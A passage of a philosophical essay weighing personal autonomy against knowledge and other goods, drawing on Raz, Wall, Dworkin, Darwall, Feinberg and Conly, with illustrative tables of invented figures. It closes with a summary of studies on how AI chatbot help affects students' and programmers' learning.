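Penner, in *Taking Raz Seriously*, quotes Raz's remark that people whose environment supports autonomy have "no choice but to be autonomous". Penner also points out that autonomy, on this view, is not a universal ground of human flourishing. Suppose a baker's son takes over the bakery because his father tells him to. In a village where every son does the same, he has a trade, a skill he can perfect and a standing among his neighbours, just as they do. In a modern city, where his friends treat their jobs as something they chose, he may make better bread but he doesn't have what they mean by a career.

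The argument does not show whether autonomy in such a society is good in itself or only useful. In a city without buses, people who cannot drive do badly, but nobody thinks driving is a human excellence, and a rich man can hire a chauffeur. If autonomy were like driving, a person with a sufficiently wise guide could do without it. Raz therefore needs the third step to mean that choice is part of the goods themselves, so that an arranged marriage lacks some of what a modern couple values in being married. That is believable about marriage, fairly believable about careers, and much less believable about knowledge, since a student who has to take calculus learns the same calculus in a modern city as in a traditional village.

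### Freedom spent on counting pebbles

Raz also holds that autonomy is valuable only when a person exercises it in pursuit of the good. Wall discusses this using Raz's example of a man who wants to count pebbles on a beach. The man must think counting them is worthwhile. It isn't, so on Raz's view counting them is not in his interests, and he gains nothing from having chosen it freely. Wall thinks this is largely correct, although he allows that getting what one wants may have some value of its own.

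If Raz is right, we cannot work out the worth of a person's autonomy separately and then add it to the worth of what she does. Two formulas with invented figures show the difference. In both, the worth of a pursuit runs from 0 to 10, and autonomy runs from 0, for someone who directs nothing, to 1. The first formula treats autonomy as a separate good and adds 10 units for full autonomy. The second multiplies autonomy by the worth of the pursuit and adds the result to that worth. It also makes autonomy worth more when a person directs it at something better, a corollary that Wall mentions.

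| Life | Worth of pursuit | Autonomy | Separate good | Conditional good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts pebbles by choice | 0 | 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| Plays a simple card game by choice | 2 | 0.8 | 10 | 3.6 |
| Does mathematics by choice | 10 | 0.8 | 18 | 18 |
| Does mathematics under orders | 10 | 0.2 | 12 | 12 |

On the first formula, a fall in autonomy from 0.8 to 0.2 always lowers the value of a life by 6 units. On the second, it lowers the value of the mathematician's life by 6 units, the card player's by 1.2 and the pebble counter's by nothing. How much knowledge would make up for a loss of autonomy therefore depends on what the person was doing with her autonomy. Hurka's curves also let this amount vary, but they give autonomy some value even in a life with no other good in it.

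A guide who changes what someone pursues also changes the value of her remaining autonomy. If the school orders the pebble counter to do mathematics instead, she has only a quarter of the autonomy she had before, but it now adds 2 units to her life, where previously her autonomy added none.

Many people will resist part of this. The conditional formula gives a score of zero both to a man who counts pebbles because he wants to and to a man who counts them because his employer has ordered him to, although the second life seems worse. Raz could explain the difference by saying that the employer wrongs the second man by dominating him. But running one's own life might also have a little value even when one runs it badly. Enoch's *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025) concludes that Raz's claim is too strong.

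According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy, the political philosopher Lucas Swaine objects that ordinary autonomy is compatible with heinous acts and recommends "ethical autonomy", or self-rule modulated by moral character, as an ideal that is good without qualification. Raz reaches a similar conclusion without redefining autonomy. A swindler who plans his own life is autonomous in Raz's sense, but his autonomy does him no good when he uses it to swindle.

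### Why Raz still limits coercion

The table seems to support coercion, because if the freedom to waste one's life is worth nothing, the state would take nothing valuable from a man who counts pebbles by forbidding him to do so. Raz agrees that losing worthless options does no morally important damage to a person's autonomy, but he objects to using coercion to remove them.

One reason against coercion is that it intentionally subjects one person's will to another's. As Burra explains, it can express an insult by treating someone as if he were not an autonomous agent, even when he loses very little. A second reason is that criminal penalties such as prison keep a man not only from a worthless pastime like counting pebbles, but from almost everything else he might do with his life, worthwhile or not. Raz therefore accepts a version of Mill's harm principle, on which only preventing harm justifies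 coercion, though unlike Mill he includes harm to the person himself. He would let a state require seat belts, pay for mathematics teaching and tax worthless pastimes, but not imprison people for choosing those pastimes.

Neither reason rules out coercion in every case. A small fine leaves nearly all of a person's other pursuits open, so the second reason hardly applies to it. The insult depends on who is coercing and why. Raz thinks that coercion by an ideal liberal state, committed to protecting its citizens' autonomy, would not insult them. The main remaining objection to a small fine for counting pebbles is the doubt that any actual government is like that.

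Raz gives much stronger protection to the pursuits a person has already made her own. In one of his examples, someone threatens to break a pianist's fingers unless the pianist complies. The pianist could have a satisfactory life without the piano, but Raz still considers his options inadequate, because all but one would end the life he has. A school that forbade a committed young composer to continue would put her in a similar but less severe position.

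A limit on coercion also requires some agreement about what counts as coercive, and Burra doubts that there is a single account. He draws on Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987), which surveys areas of law from contracts to forced confessions. Informal pressure may count as coercion in some of these areas, but the standard may be much higher for judging moral responsibility. So a father's disappointment might make us doubt that his daughter chose the violin, without making us say that he forced her.

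### Wall on valuable lives and Gauguin

Wall, who was Raz's doctoral student, explains in *The legacy of Joseph Raz* how Raz used autonomy to join liberalism to perfectionism. Wall's own book, *Liberalism, Perfectionism and Restraint* (1998), defends a similar combination, arguing that a strong commitment to autonomy is compatible with a government promoting valuable pursuits and discouraging base ones. In the part called *Autonomy and perfectionism*, he gives autonomy "pride of place" and argues that a model citizen of a modern western society should accept a political morality of this kind. He discusses other values only indirectly, so he does not show that autonomy matters more than knowledge or achievement.

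*Autonomy and Options* defends the more modest view that autonomy is one good among many, and that people have an interest in valuable autonomous lives, which may not be the most autonomous lives they could have. Wall notes that something can be good for a person even if the greatest possible amount of it is not. A mathematics student who chose the hour of every lecture and the order of every seminar would direct more of her life, but her life would probably not be better.

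If more autonomy brings no benefit beyond some point, then giving up autonomy above that point is no loss. The university student in the earlier example went from 64 units of autonomy to 49. If the benefit stops at 50, only one of the 15 units she gave up was a real loss. However, Wall does not think that the benefit stops as soon as a person has enough options to count as autonomous. If Henry already has an adequate range of options, we still have a reason to add another that would engage him, though the burden on other people may outweigh it.

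Wall also disagrees with Raz about immoral options. He uses Bernard Williams's portrait of the painter Gauguin, which Williams did not offer as accurate biography. In it, Gauguin abandons his family and goes to Polynesia to paint his masterpieces. Abandoning his family is wrong, and Raz holds that the ideal of autonomy requires only morally acceptable options. On Raz's view, then, the chance to go seems to contribute nothing to Gauguin's autonomy.

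Wall thinks this is a mistake, because a person can pursue the good in a bad way. Painting is worthwhile even when the painter has wronged people to do it. Raz requires autonomy to aim at what is good, which is weaker than requiring it to aim at what is best. Gauguin has also invested so much in his art that he may need the chance to pursue it if he is to lead his life on his own terms. Wall concedes that the same paintings would have added more to Gauguin's life if he had made them without deserting anyone.

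Gauguin's interest in leaving his children to paint in Polynesia does not give him a claim to do so. For Wall, a person has a claim only when her interest is weighty enough to justify imposing duties on others, and nobody has a claim to treat others wrongly. A relative who kept Gauguin at home for his children's sake might therefore be justified, and she would not be acting paternalistically, but she should admit that he has lost something. A friend who kept him at home for his own good would need a different argument, because painting in Polynesia might well have been the better life for him.

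The friend might point out that the paintings could fail. Williams thinks only success could justify Gauguin's decision, success depends partly on luck, and even a successful Gauguin could not justify himself to the people he let down. Wall replies that good choices are not always the safest ones, so taking the risk might be a valuable exercise of autonomy even if it ends in failure. By the same reasoning, a student who turns down her mentor's safer problem for one of her own may gain something even if she fails, and the earlier calculation of expected achievement left out that gain.

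### Goods that nobody can rank

If mathematics and music have no correct ranking, a mentor's expertise may not help the student choose between them. By Raz's test, two valuable options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and there is, or could be, a third option that is better than one of them but not better than the other. Suppose the student has places to study mathematics and music, and neither seems better. The mathematics department then adds a small grant, which makes mathematics better than it was without the grant. If mathematics and music had been exactly equal, the grant would have made mathematics the better option. But she may reasonably still be torn, and in that case the options were incommensurable.

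Wall takes the next step from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, and calls the situation "creative pluralism". Nozick supposed that there is no uniquely correct ranking of valuable things, no single best mix of them and no fixed schedule of trade-offs. A person's individuality, he wrote, finds expression "in the interstices of the objective rankings of value", and the pattern that she chooses and lives is itself objectively valuable. Applied to the student and her mentor, the argument has four steps:

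1. Some mixes of music and mathematics are neither better nor worse than others.
2. Among these, there is no best mix for the mentor to discover, however much he knows about both subjects.
3. So when the student chooses one, she is not guessing at an answer that he could have given her.
4. Putting the mix together herself adds a value to her life that he cannot supply by choosing the same mix for her.

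The fourth step is essential. Without it, the mentor could reply that if no mix is better, it does not matter who picks one, and he may as well toss a coin for her. The fourth step answers him by showing that choosing for her involves a loss with no corresponding gain. Unlike Hurka, someone who uses this argument need not say how many units of autonomy a unit of knowledge is worth.

But the argument establishes less than it seems to. Suppose that the student would have chosen music and her mentor makes her take mathematics. Either subject would be better for her if she chose it than if it were imposed. It does not follow that choosing music would be better for her than having mathematics imposed. If the two subjects are incommensurable, the added value of choosing may be like the small grant, which improves one option without making it better than the other. She can fairly say that the mentor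 cannot show he has improved her life, but she cannot show that he has made it worse.

Creative pluralism also protects the trades people make themselves. If autonomy and knowledge are incommensurable, nobody can show that a student who chooses to spend three years under a mentor's direction has made a bad trade. Deciding how much of her life to direct is then one of the ways she gives it a pattern.

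Wall has proposed a political version. According to the Stanford encyclopedia's entry on perfectionism, it holds that, to the extent that the state promotes the good, it should be neutral in its support between ideals of the good that have adherents in the society and that reason cannot rank. A government that followed this principle could fund both orchestras and mathematics departments, and could favour either over something worthless. It could not use its funding to push young people from music into mathematics because it considered mathematics the higher calling.

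### When one option is plainly better

Suppose the student has decided on mathematics and is choosing between two courses. They cost the same and take the same time, but the first has better teachers, leads to more careers and leaves her more hours for music. Her mentor can identify the better course, and creative pluralism gives her choice no special role. If he should still leave the decision to her, there must be another reason. She may understand the subject better if she sees for herself why the first course is better, or she may have a right to decide.

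A large enough difference between incommensurable goods can also settle a choice. Music and mathematics may have no general ranking, but an outstanding career in mathematics still looks better than thirty years of composing music that the composer herself knows is dull. A small grant does not make mathematics the better choice, but a large enough gap between what she could do in each subject might. The mentor's advice therefore matters more as the gap widens. He can also rule out any plan that offers her less music and less mathematics than another she is equally free to follow. He cannot rank the remaining plans, and the argument from creative pluralism applies to her choice among them.

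Advisers will disagree about how large that set is. A mentor who thinks friendship matters very little may find it obvious that the student should move to a distant university, while her parents see two good lives that nobody can rank. The mentor can test his judgment by asking what could be said for staying. If he finds a serious reason, he should be less confident that leaving is plainly better.

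The set also changes as she lives. Raz argues that the longer and more deeply a person is committed to a project, the harder it is for her to replace it, and that people partly create their own reasons as they make their lives. Two careers that were incommensurable for the student at sixteen may not be so at thirty, when one of them includes fourteen years of her own work. An adviser who compares only the careers' future prospects might say that giving those years any weight commits the sunk-cost fallacy. Enoch finds a lesson about that supposed fallacy in Raz's account, which makes sense, since abandoning the work would change what the earlier years amounted to.

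### Good lives in traditional communities

Many people have lived well in communities where custom or family settled most of what modern people expect to choose. A woman in an Old Order Amish community in the United States might have close friends, a strong faith, great skill in her work, and a thorough knowledge of her land and neighbours. A self-directed city lawyer may have less of all these. If autonomy is the centre of a good life, her life lacks that centre, which is hard to believe and sounds condescending.

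Raz can agree about whole societies of this kind. He thought that in some past societies that were not repressive, parents arranged marriages and custom determined careers, yet people could still spend their lives in worthwhile pursuits. His argument for autonomy starts from the practices of modern societies, so it does not apply to those societies. But the Amish woman lives in a community inside a modern society, and it isn't clear whose practices should count in her case. Marriage and work get their meaning from her community, while the laws, markets and towns around it belong to a society where people are assumed to choose how they live.

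Raz recommended tolerating communities whose cultures do not support autonomy. He thought that a society committed to autonomy has some reason to draw them into its own way of life. But breaking them up by force, he argued, could leave their members unable to live well anywhere, because they would not have developed the abilities needed in the wider society. He thought these communities should be able to continue as long as they offer their members, including the young, acceptable prospects.

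Wall uses the Amish to criticize Raz's account of adequate options. Raz's test is whether a person's options let her exercise, over the course of her life, all the capacities that human beings have an innate drive to use, such as moving about, stimulating the senses, and engaging the imagination, the affections and the mind. The Amish seem to pass, but Wall thinks their community is clearly not autonomous, so the test must be too easy. A longer list of drives might give a different result, though Wall is a little suspicious of completing the list for that purpose. An Amish reader could draw the opposite conclusion, that people who use all these capacities have as much self-direction as they need.

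On the view in *Autonomy and Options*, the woman's life lacks autonomy but may contain more of several other goods, and there may be no correct way to rank her life against the lawyer's. This answers the objection, but it largely gives up the idea that autonomy is central to a good life. Most people would also be worse off without friendship, and nobody concludes from this that friendship governs the other goods.

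The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another criticism, that emphasis on autonomy leaves too little room for attachment, loyalty and tradition. Some communitarian philosophers add that people cannot step back from all their relationships and judge them from outside, since even the language they would use to do so comes from other people. Neither Raz nor Wall thinks autonomy requires this. Wall thinks autonomy gives us a reason to preserve some traditions, because people build their lives around them. A fifty-year-old Amish farmer could lose the life he has chosen if rapid change dissolved his community.

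His sixteen-year-old daughter may need some of that change to have options that engage her. So the conflict Wall sees within a single life, between keeping to one's plans and staying open to new ones, also arises between people. Wall suspects that no set of options would be adequate for every member of a modern society, so protecting the father's autonomy could reduce his daughter's.

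## Unwanted goods and the right to decide for oneself

An adviser who is sure that the Amish farmer's daughter would have a better life outside her community still has to justify making her leave. Two arguments could count against this even if autonomy is only one good among several. Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher (not the Gerald Dworkin who defined paternalism), and Will Kymlicka argue that nothing improves a person's life unless she accepts it as valuable. If they are right, forcing a good on her that she does not value adds nothing to her life that could outweigh her loss of self-direction. The moral philosopher Stephen Darwall and Joel Feinberg argue that some decisions are hers to make, so the adviser could wrong her by overruling her even if she gained a great deal.

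### No benefit without acceptance

Philosophers call Dworkin and Kymlicka's claim the endorsement constraint. As Sládeček (2021) explains in *Perfectionism and Endorsement Constraint*, Kymlicka thinks that a life goes better only if the person leads it "from the inside", according to her own beliefs about value. A state that overrides those beliefs to improve her life therefore defeats its own purpose. In the usual example, the police march a man to church although he thinks prayer is pointless, and he does not seem to gain whatever believers gain there.

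Hurka's reply, "Indirect Perfectionism" (1995), distinguishes a strong form of the constraint from a weak one. On the strong form, an activity adds nothing to a person's life if she does not accept it as valuable. On the weak form, it can add something without her acceptance, but adds considerably more with it. In the invented figures below, an activity's worth runs from 0 to 10, and accepting the activity doubles what it adds to the student's life.

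| Activity | Worth | Does she accept it? | Strong form | Weak form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 10 | Yes | 20 | 20 |
| Mathematics | 10 | No | 0 | 10 |
| Composing | 8 | Yes | 16 | 16 |
| Card games | 2 | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| Counting pebbles | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 |

Making the student do mathematics that she never accepts leaves her worse off under both forms if she would otherwise compose. If she would otherwise play cards, it lowers her score from 4 to 0 under the strong form but raises it from 4 to 10 under the weak one. Kymlicka therefore needs the strong form to show that imposing a good is always self-defeating.

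Hurka thinks the strong form is absurd, because it implies that an activity loses all its value when the person doubts that it is any good. Sládeček gives the example of Kafka, whose work was extraordinary even though he was dissatisfied with it. The example is not decisive, because Dworkin's claim is about what makes a life better for the person living it. He can agree that the novels are great and deny that writing them did Kafka any good, though that is also hard to believe.

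A defender can make the strong form more plausible by requiring less than full approval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on perfectionism describes citizens who have no opinion about art and visit museums only because the government gives them a tax break. They do not affirm the value of what they see, but they are not alienated from it, and perhaps that is enough for them to benefit. But weakening the condition lets more imposed trades satisfy it. Richard Arneson points out that someone can think an activity valuable without making it one of her aims. A student who respects mathematics but doesn't want to do it would then meet the condition, and her school could keep her in the class without violating the constraint.

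Hurka also argues that the constraint has little force against bans. If the state bans only the worst of ten activities, a person can still choose among the other nine by her own judgment. In the table, a woman who gives up counting pebbles for card games, which she also likes, goes from 0 to 4 on both forms. Sládeček objects that she loses the pleasure of her old pastime, which may be a real loss even if the pastime is worthless.

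Hurka also describes a philosopher who wants to read philosophy but keeps watching television until his wife makes him stop, which gives him a better life by his own standards. Sládeček accepts that a wife might do this but not that the police might, because he thinks people give those close to them a permission that they do not give the state. He seems right about this difference, but it concerns who may interfere, and the philosopher gains as much from reading whether his wife or the police make him stop watching.

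Dworkin defends the constraint by describing the good life as a skilled response to the challenge of living. He denies that others can improve this challenge when they have "narrowed, simplified, and bowdlerized" it in advance. But other people always shape a person's circumstances, and it is not obvious why a student cannot respond well to a school's rules too. Dworkin answers that the free choices of millions of people, rather than the decisions of political majorities, should create the environment in which each of them lives. This looks like a claim about who has the right to shape people's options, and someone could accept it without believing that an unwanted good is worthless.

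### When acceptance comes later

At thirty, the violinist values the practice she did not value at seven. Dworkin concedes that paternalism may be acceptable when people come to endorse it, but within limits that *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2009), a critique of his work, calls arbitrary. The limit that excludes endorsement produced by hypnosis is easy to defend. But if later endorsement counts, the requirement of endorsement may even favour coercion. Arneson imagines a person who would drift from one set of goals to another without really affirming any of them. Coercion might push her into a way of life that she comes to affirm as the best for her. Sládeček replies that she might still look back on the drifting years as worthwhile.

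The school cannot know in advance whether the student will come to accept mathematics, so it has to estimate the chance. If we use the figures in the table and ignore the years before she accepts it, the strong form makes mathematics a better prospect than composing only if the chance is above 80 per cent, and a better prospect than playing cards only if it is above 20 per cent. On the weak form, the chance must be above 60 per cent for mathematics to be better than composing, but mathematics is better than cards even if there is no chance she will accept it. A constraint that allows for later acceptance therefore gives a school reason to be cautious but does not forbid the trade.

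People also come to reject things they once valued. Wilkinson (2003), in *Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint*, argues that no interpretation of the constraint gives sensible results in these cases. He cites Derek Parfit's example of poets whose judgment of their own work gets worse as they age. A woman might write fine poems at thirty, know that they are fine, and despise them at seventy. If a person's final opinion decides, the poems turn out not to have been good for her. If a person's opinion at the time decides, the violinist's childhood practice cannot have benefited her, however grateful she later is. If acceptance at any time is enough, the constraint rules out very little.

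Dworkin's main argument for the constraint appeals to integrity, or living by one's own convictions. Wilkinson thinks integrity does not support Dworkin's opposition to paternalism, and one of Dworkin's own examples shows why. A Jehovah's Witness asks for a blood transfusion, which his faith forbids. Dworkin thinks the man's right to autonomy entitles him to it. But the man is choosing against his own convictions, so integrity seems to count against giving him the blood. If he should get it, the reason must be that he is entitled to decide.

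### Autonomy as a claim

Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, distinguishes autonomy as a benefit, which people who care about someone will want her to have, from autonomy as a claim, which she can demand that they respect. In his example, parents may insist that their small daughter eat her broccoli, and may properly consider only her welfare in deciding. They may not insist when she comes home in middle age, even if they have taken account of the value of her making her own choices and concluded that she would still be better off eating it. They would almost certainly be mistaken about that, but Darwall thinks the main objection is that they would fail to respect her authority to decide.

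The claim also covers choices that are not meant to benefit the person who makes them. Darwall mentions environmentalists who work tirelessly for results that may come long after their deaths. A student might give up mathematics to look after her brother. Her claim to decide is just as strong even if she knows she would flourish more at university.

Darwall uses another case to distinguish a claim from a good to promote. Suppose you could shock someone out of interfering with a stranger's autonomy by interfering in exactly the same way with a third person's. If autonomy is simply good, the two outcomes are equal, and you have no reason on balance to hold back. On this view, if you could protect two strangers, you would have reason to interfere. But if each person has a claim against you, you have a reason not to violate it yourself, whatever someone else would then do. Hurka's way of weighing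 autonomy cannot account for this reason.

Feinberg's comparison with national sovereignty makes the claim very strict. Begon, in *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, quotes his remark that "there is no such thing as a 'trivial interference' with personal sovereignty". But Feinberg protects only voluntary choices, and allows what he calls soft paternalism, which protects people from the harmful effects of choices that are not really theirs. In Mill's example, a man is about to walk onto a rotten bridge, and others may stop him to make sure he knows its condition. For Feinberg, a choice may also not be fully voluntary if the person is under pressure, upset, reasoning badly or acting without much thought.

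Few choices are fully voluntary by these standards, so soft paternalism could let officials interfere a great deal. As Begon warns, they might decide that a choice is involuntary because they distrust the kind of person who makes it. A headmaster could say that a sixteen-year-old who gives up mathematics cannot have thought it through. To respect her claim, he would have to judge how she decided without treating the decision itself as proof that she made it badly.

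### Perfectionism and insult

The political philosopher Jonathan Quong extends the objection to policies that coerce nobody. In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), he argues that a state treats its citizens paternalistically when it encourages some pursuits because they are better. It presumes that some citizens are not fully capable of forming, pursuing and revising their own idea of a good life, and so denies their equal moral status. On this view, even a scholarship meant to draw young people into mathematics is insulting.

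Some perfectionist policies do not fit this description. A government might fund an orchestra because great music is worth having, without thinking anyone needs help to live well. Sládeček adds that people can approve of public support for goods they do not pursue themselves. Someone who will never visit a historic building may be glad the state preserves it, and a man who prefers television has no good reason to complain when his council builds running paths.

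Where the policy really is meant to improve people's choices, perfectionists reply that presuming someone can make mistakes does not insult them. A state also enforces laws about justice that some citizens mistakenly reject, and nobody thinks this denies their equal status. The comparison is imperfect, since laws about justice protect other people, whereas the student's choice of subject mainly affects her. Begon describes a view on which distrust may be justified but we still should not act on it. On this view, a person's autonomy gives others an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. So a mentor may correctly think that the student chooses badly and still have to set that belief aside when deciding whether to overrule her.

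Matthew Kramer, another political philosopher, compares perfectionist governments to a village busybody who hands out homemade fudge to inspire her neighbours to live properly. Tahzib (2019), in *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism*, answers that this begs the question against perfectionists who think states have a duty to promote good lives, since carrying out a duty is not meddling. This is a fair reply, but it does not justify compulsion, just as a doctor's duty to offer treatment does not remove a competent patient's right to refuse it.

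The Stanford encyclopedia's entry on perfectionism describes two ideas of respect that philosophers bring to this dispute:

- Respect for a person's reasoning requires the state to respect her ability to examine and revise her idea of the good, and to give her valid reasons for what it does.
- Respect for her doctrines requires the state to respect the ideas of the good that she actually holds, even mistaken ones, if she arrived at them reasonably and they are part of her sense of who she is.

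A perfectionist government can satisfy the first requirement. If it openly argues that mathematics is worth supporting, it treats citizens as people who can follow an argument, while the school's misleading form does not. The second requirement protects more, but how much depends on what counts as reasonable. If citizens must keep revising their views in the light of evidence, many popular ideas of the good will not count as reasonable, and the state may favour others over them. If any sincere search for meaning is enough, the state must respect astrology too, and it is then unclear how respecting a person's doctrines respects her as someone who can reason.

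Neither idea quite explains what the parents in Darwall's example do wrong. They could give their daughter excellent reasons for eating broccoli before making her eat it, and her dislike of broccoli is unlikely to be part of her identity. Her complaint is that, as an adult, she should decide what she eats for dinner.

### Colburn's answer to Quong

Quong also challenges perfectionists who, like Raz, value autonomy and want to limit coercion. Raz's argument that criminal penalties close off good options as well as bad ones depends on how penalties happen to work, and a precise enough penalty might remove only the bad options. If the perfectionist says instead that coercion is wrong because it dominates or insults people, Quong thinks she will have to oppose subsidies for the same reason. Colburn (2012), in *In Defence of Comprehensive Liberalism*, tries to escape this dilemma by linking autonomy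 to responsibility. In outline, he argues:

1. Successful coercion always reduces a person's responsibility for how her life goes.
2. An autonomous person is responsible for how her life goes, so whatever reduces her responsibility reduces her autonomy.
3. Someone committed to autonomy must not reduce a person's autonomy unless there are reasons that concern other people.
4. Therefore, someone committed to autonomy must not coerce a person solely for her own good.

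Responsibility here requires that a person's life go as it does because of her own free and intentional actions, and that it be appropriate to hold her to account for it, for example by praising or blaming her. A student who passes an examination because her father threatened to throw her out of the house deserves some credit for the work, but less for deciding to do it.

Colburn thinks the third step is uncontroversial, but Wall would accept a restriction now that leaves a student more autonomous over her whole life. To rule that out, Colburn would have to say that her autonomy may not be reduced now even to increase it later. He would then be treating autonomy as a claim she has against others, and could no longer rely only on the idea that it is part of a good life.

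### Conly's case for coercion

In *Against Autonomy*, Sarah Conly (2013) argues that respect for autonomy should not stop governments from protecting people from themselves. She proposes banning cigarettes and trans fats, making restaurants reduce their portions, requiring people to save more and limiting how much they can borrow. She draws on psychology and behavioural economics, which she thinks show that people often reason too badly to reach their own goals and that education does little to help. When she wrote, about 20 per cent of American adults still smoked.

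Conly imagines a man about to drink antifreeze that he takes for a sports drink. If he will not listen, she would grab his arm, and she thinks it would be cruel to respect his judgment and let him drink. She argues that many ordinary choices are mistakes of the same kind. She sees no natural line between informed and uninformed choices, or between making cigarettes too expensive to buy and making them illegal, so she thinks we should weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each measure.

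Feinberg would also stop the man from drinking antifreeze, because the man does not know what he is drinking. The example therefore does not refute Feinberg, and Conly needs the harder case of smokers who know the risks. She thinks these smokers often fail to appreciate the risks, and that most of them wish they had never started.

Conly's argument is paternalist but not perfectionist, because she wants to help people achieve their own ends and does not need to say that health or knowledge is good for those who do not care about it. Her argument would support correcting a student who wants to be an engineer and drops mathematics without realizing that engineers need it, but not keeping the student in the class if she wants to compose music and understands what she is giving up. Conly's evidence is about how badly people pursue their ends, so a perfectionist who used it would still have to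 show that the school knows better than the student which ends are worth pursuing.

### How strong the claim is

Suppose the student dropped mathematics, is now thirty, and would almost certainly become a distinguished mathematician if someone forced her to take a two-year course. If her claim to decide is absolute, that prospect is irrelevant. So is the prospect of saving her life if she risks it voluntarily, and a law that makes her wear a seat belt for her own sake is wrong. Begon notes that hardly anyone goes this far, and that even anti-paternalist philosophers usually defend only a presumption against paternalism. People who accept an absolute claim are also more tempted to call a disastrous choice involuntary, because they have no other way to justify stopping it.

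If large gains can override the claim, it works like a threshold. On Hurka's curves, even a small overall gain is a reason to make someone trade autonomy for knowledge. If she has a claim, a small gain does not count, though a much larger one might. Darwall allows that we can read the reason against interfering as one that other reasons may outweigh. A seat-belt law could meet the threshold because it prevents deaths while restricting people very little. The compulsory course might meet it too if distinction in mathematics were valuable enough. People who find that unacceptable will have to set the threshold higher or say that only preventing grave harm can override the claim.

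Alternatively, the claim may limit only the means that others use. They may not threaten, deceive or command the thirty-year-old, but they may argue with her or offer her a paid place on the course. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks that even an offer can be manipulative when it deliberately changes the payoffs of someone's options, and insulting too, because it treats her as unable to decide on the merits. That seems truer of a large bonus than of a salary that lets her afford the course.

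### Giving up the power to reverse a trade

A person's right to decide for herself allows her to trade some autonomy for other goods. If she asks a mentor to choose her courses, for example, the mentor acts on her authority. Colburn's argument also allows this trade, because the outcome depends on her free choice and she remains responsible for it. Under the endorsement constraint, she can benefit from the arrangement as long as she accepts what she is learning.

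It is less clear that she may give up the power to end the arrangement. Suppose she signs an agreement that lets her mentor hold her to mathematics for three years, and after one year she calmly asks to leave. If the strong form of the endorsement constraint is right and she no longer values mathematics, the remaining two years will add nothing to her life unless she changes her mind again. Her mentor could not then justify holding her to the agreement by its benefit to her, though he could still point out that she agreed.

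Feinberg leans the other way if she expressly made the agreement irrevocable. Yet Begon notes that both Mill and Feinberg would let the state prohibit voluntary slavery. Mill's reason was that a man who sells himself gives up the freedom that justified leaving the choice to him. A soft paternalist could argue instead that the state may ban a harmful practice because people often enter such agreements without choosing fully voluntarily. Both reasons are weak when applied to three years of mathematics, but they become stronger as the agreement covers more of her life for longer.

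Darwall's account suggests a simpler limit. He treats the authority to demand respect for one's choices as part of the dignity of persons, and if people cannot give their dignity away, perhaps they cannot give this authority away either. The student could let her mentor decide today and still be entitled to take the decision back tomorrow. But this limit would also stop her from making some useful commitments. For example, if she knows that she panics before examinations, she may want him to ignore anything she says that week.

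A delay would meet most of that need. She could agree that he will ignore any request to leave until two weeks have passed, and that he must then release her if she still wants to go. If he has turned down other pupils to make room for her, she may owe him some compensation for leaving early, but it does not follow that she owes him two more years of mathematics.

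## Trials of AI help in learning

The earlier examples of trading autonomy for knowledge used invented figures. Since 2023, researchers have run experiments in which only some learners can hand part of their work to an AI system, and have then tested what each group learned. Most of the systems are chatbots like ChatGPT, which can give a student a hint or the whole answer, so a learner or a school can choose how much of the work to hand over.

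### Two chatbots in a mathematics class

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, the trial took place in autumn 2023 in about fifty classrooms across three grades. Pupils had four ninety-minute sessions, which covered about 15 per cent of the term's mathematics.

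In each session, pupils worked through practice problems and then took an exam without help. During practice, the control group had only the textbook and course notes. A second group also had GPT Base, an ordinary chat window using OpenAI's GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but gave hints instead of answers. Teachers gave input on the hints.

On the practice problems, pupils with GPT Base did 48 per cent better than the control group, and those with GPT Tutor 127 per cent better. On the exam, the GPT Base group did 17 per cent worse than the control group, while the GPT Tutor group did about as well. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports no positive effect on the exam. So withholding answers prevented the harm, but the pupils learned no more than they would have from a textbook.

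Pupils with GPT Base often asked for solutions and copied them, and they didn't think they had learned any less. They were handing over decisions, since solving a problem is largely a matter of deciding what to try next. The researchers could see this in the pupils' conversations with the chatbot, but they mainly measured grades rather than how far pupils directed their own work. GPT Tutor gave pupils fewer options than GPT Base, and the researchers decided who got which.

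Other studies had similar results. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) describes a series of randomised trials with 1,222 people, on tasks including mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better with AI help, but when they lost it they did significantly worse than people who had never had it, and were more likely to give up. Giving up sooner is a sign of the loss of capacity that Mill feared from disuse, and here the researchers did measure it. But according to the newsletter theslowai, the effect appeared after ten to fifteen minutes of help, so it may be a passing change of mood or expectation.

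Longer-term evidence is less controlled. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) use ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics programme, covering 3.2 million learning interactions. They conclude that generative AI reduced the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they built. The students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so other changes over the decade could account for part of the difference. Dolan (2026) reports an experiment in which people who relied on AI to study new material tended to remember less of it weeks later. Neither study was designed to measure self-direction.

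### Programmers learning a new tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 adults rather than classroom pupils, who may not care much about the material. Most were freelance or professional software developers, and all had to learn Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Half could use a chatbot that could write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

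The group with the chatbot scored 17 percentage points lower, averaging 50 per cent against 67, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The group was not significantly faster. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the programmers by how they used the chatbot.

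| Use of the chatbot | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code and pasted it in | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a question or two, then delegated all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly asked it to find or check errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
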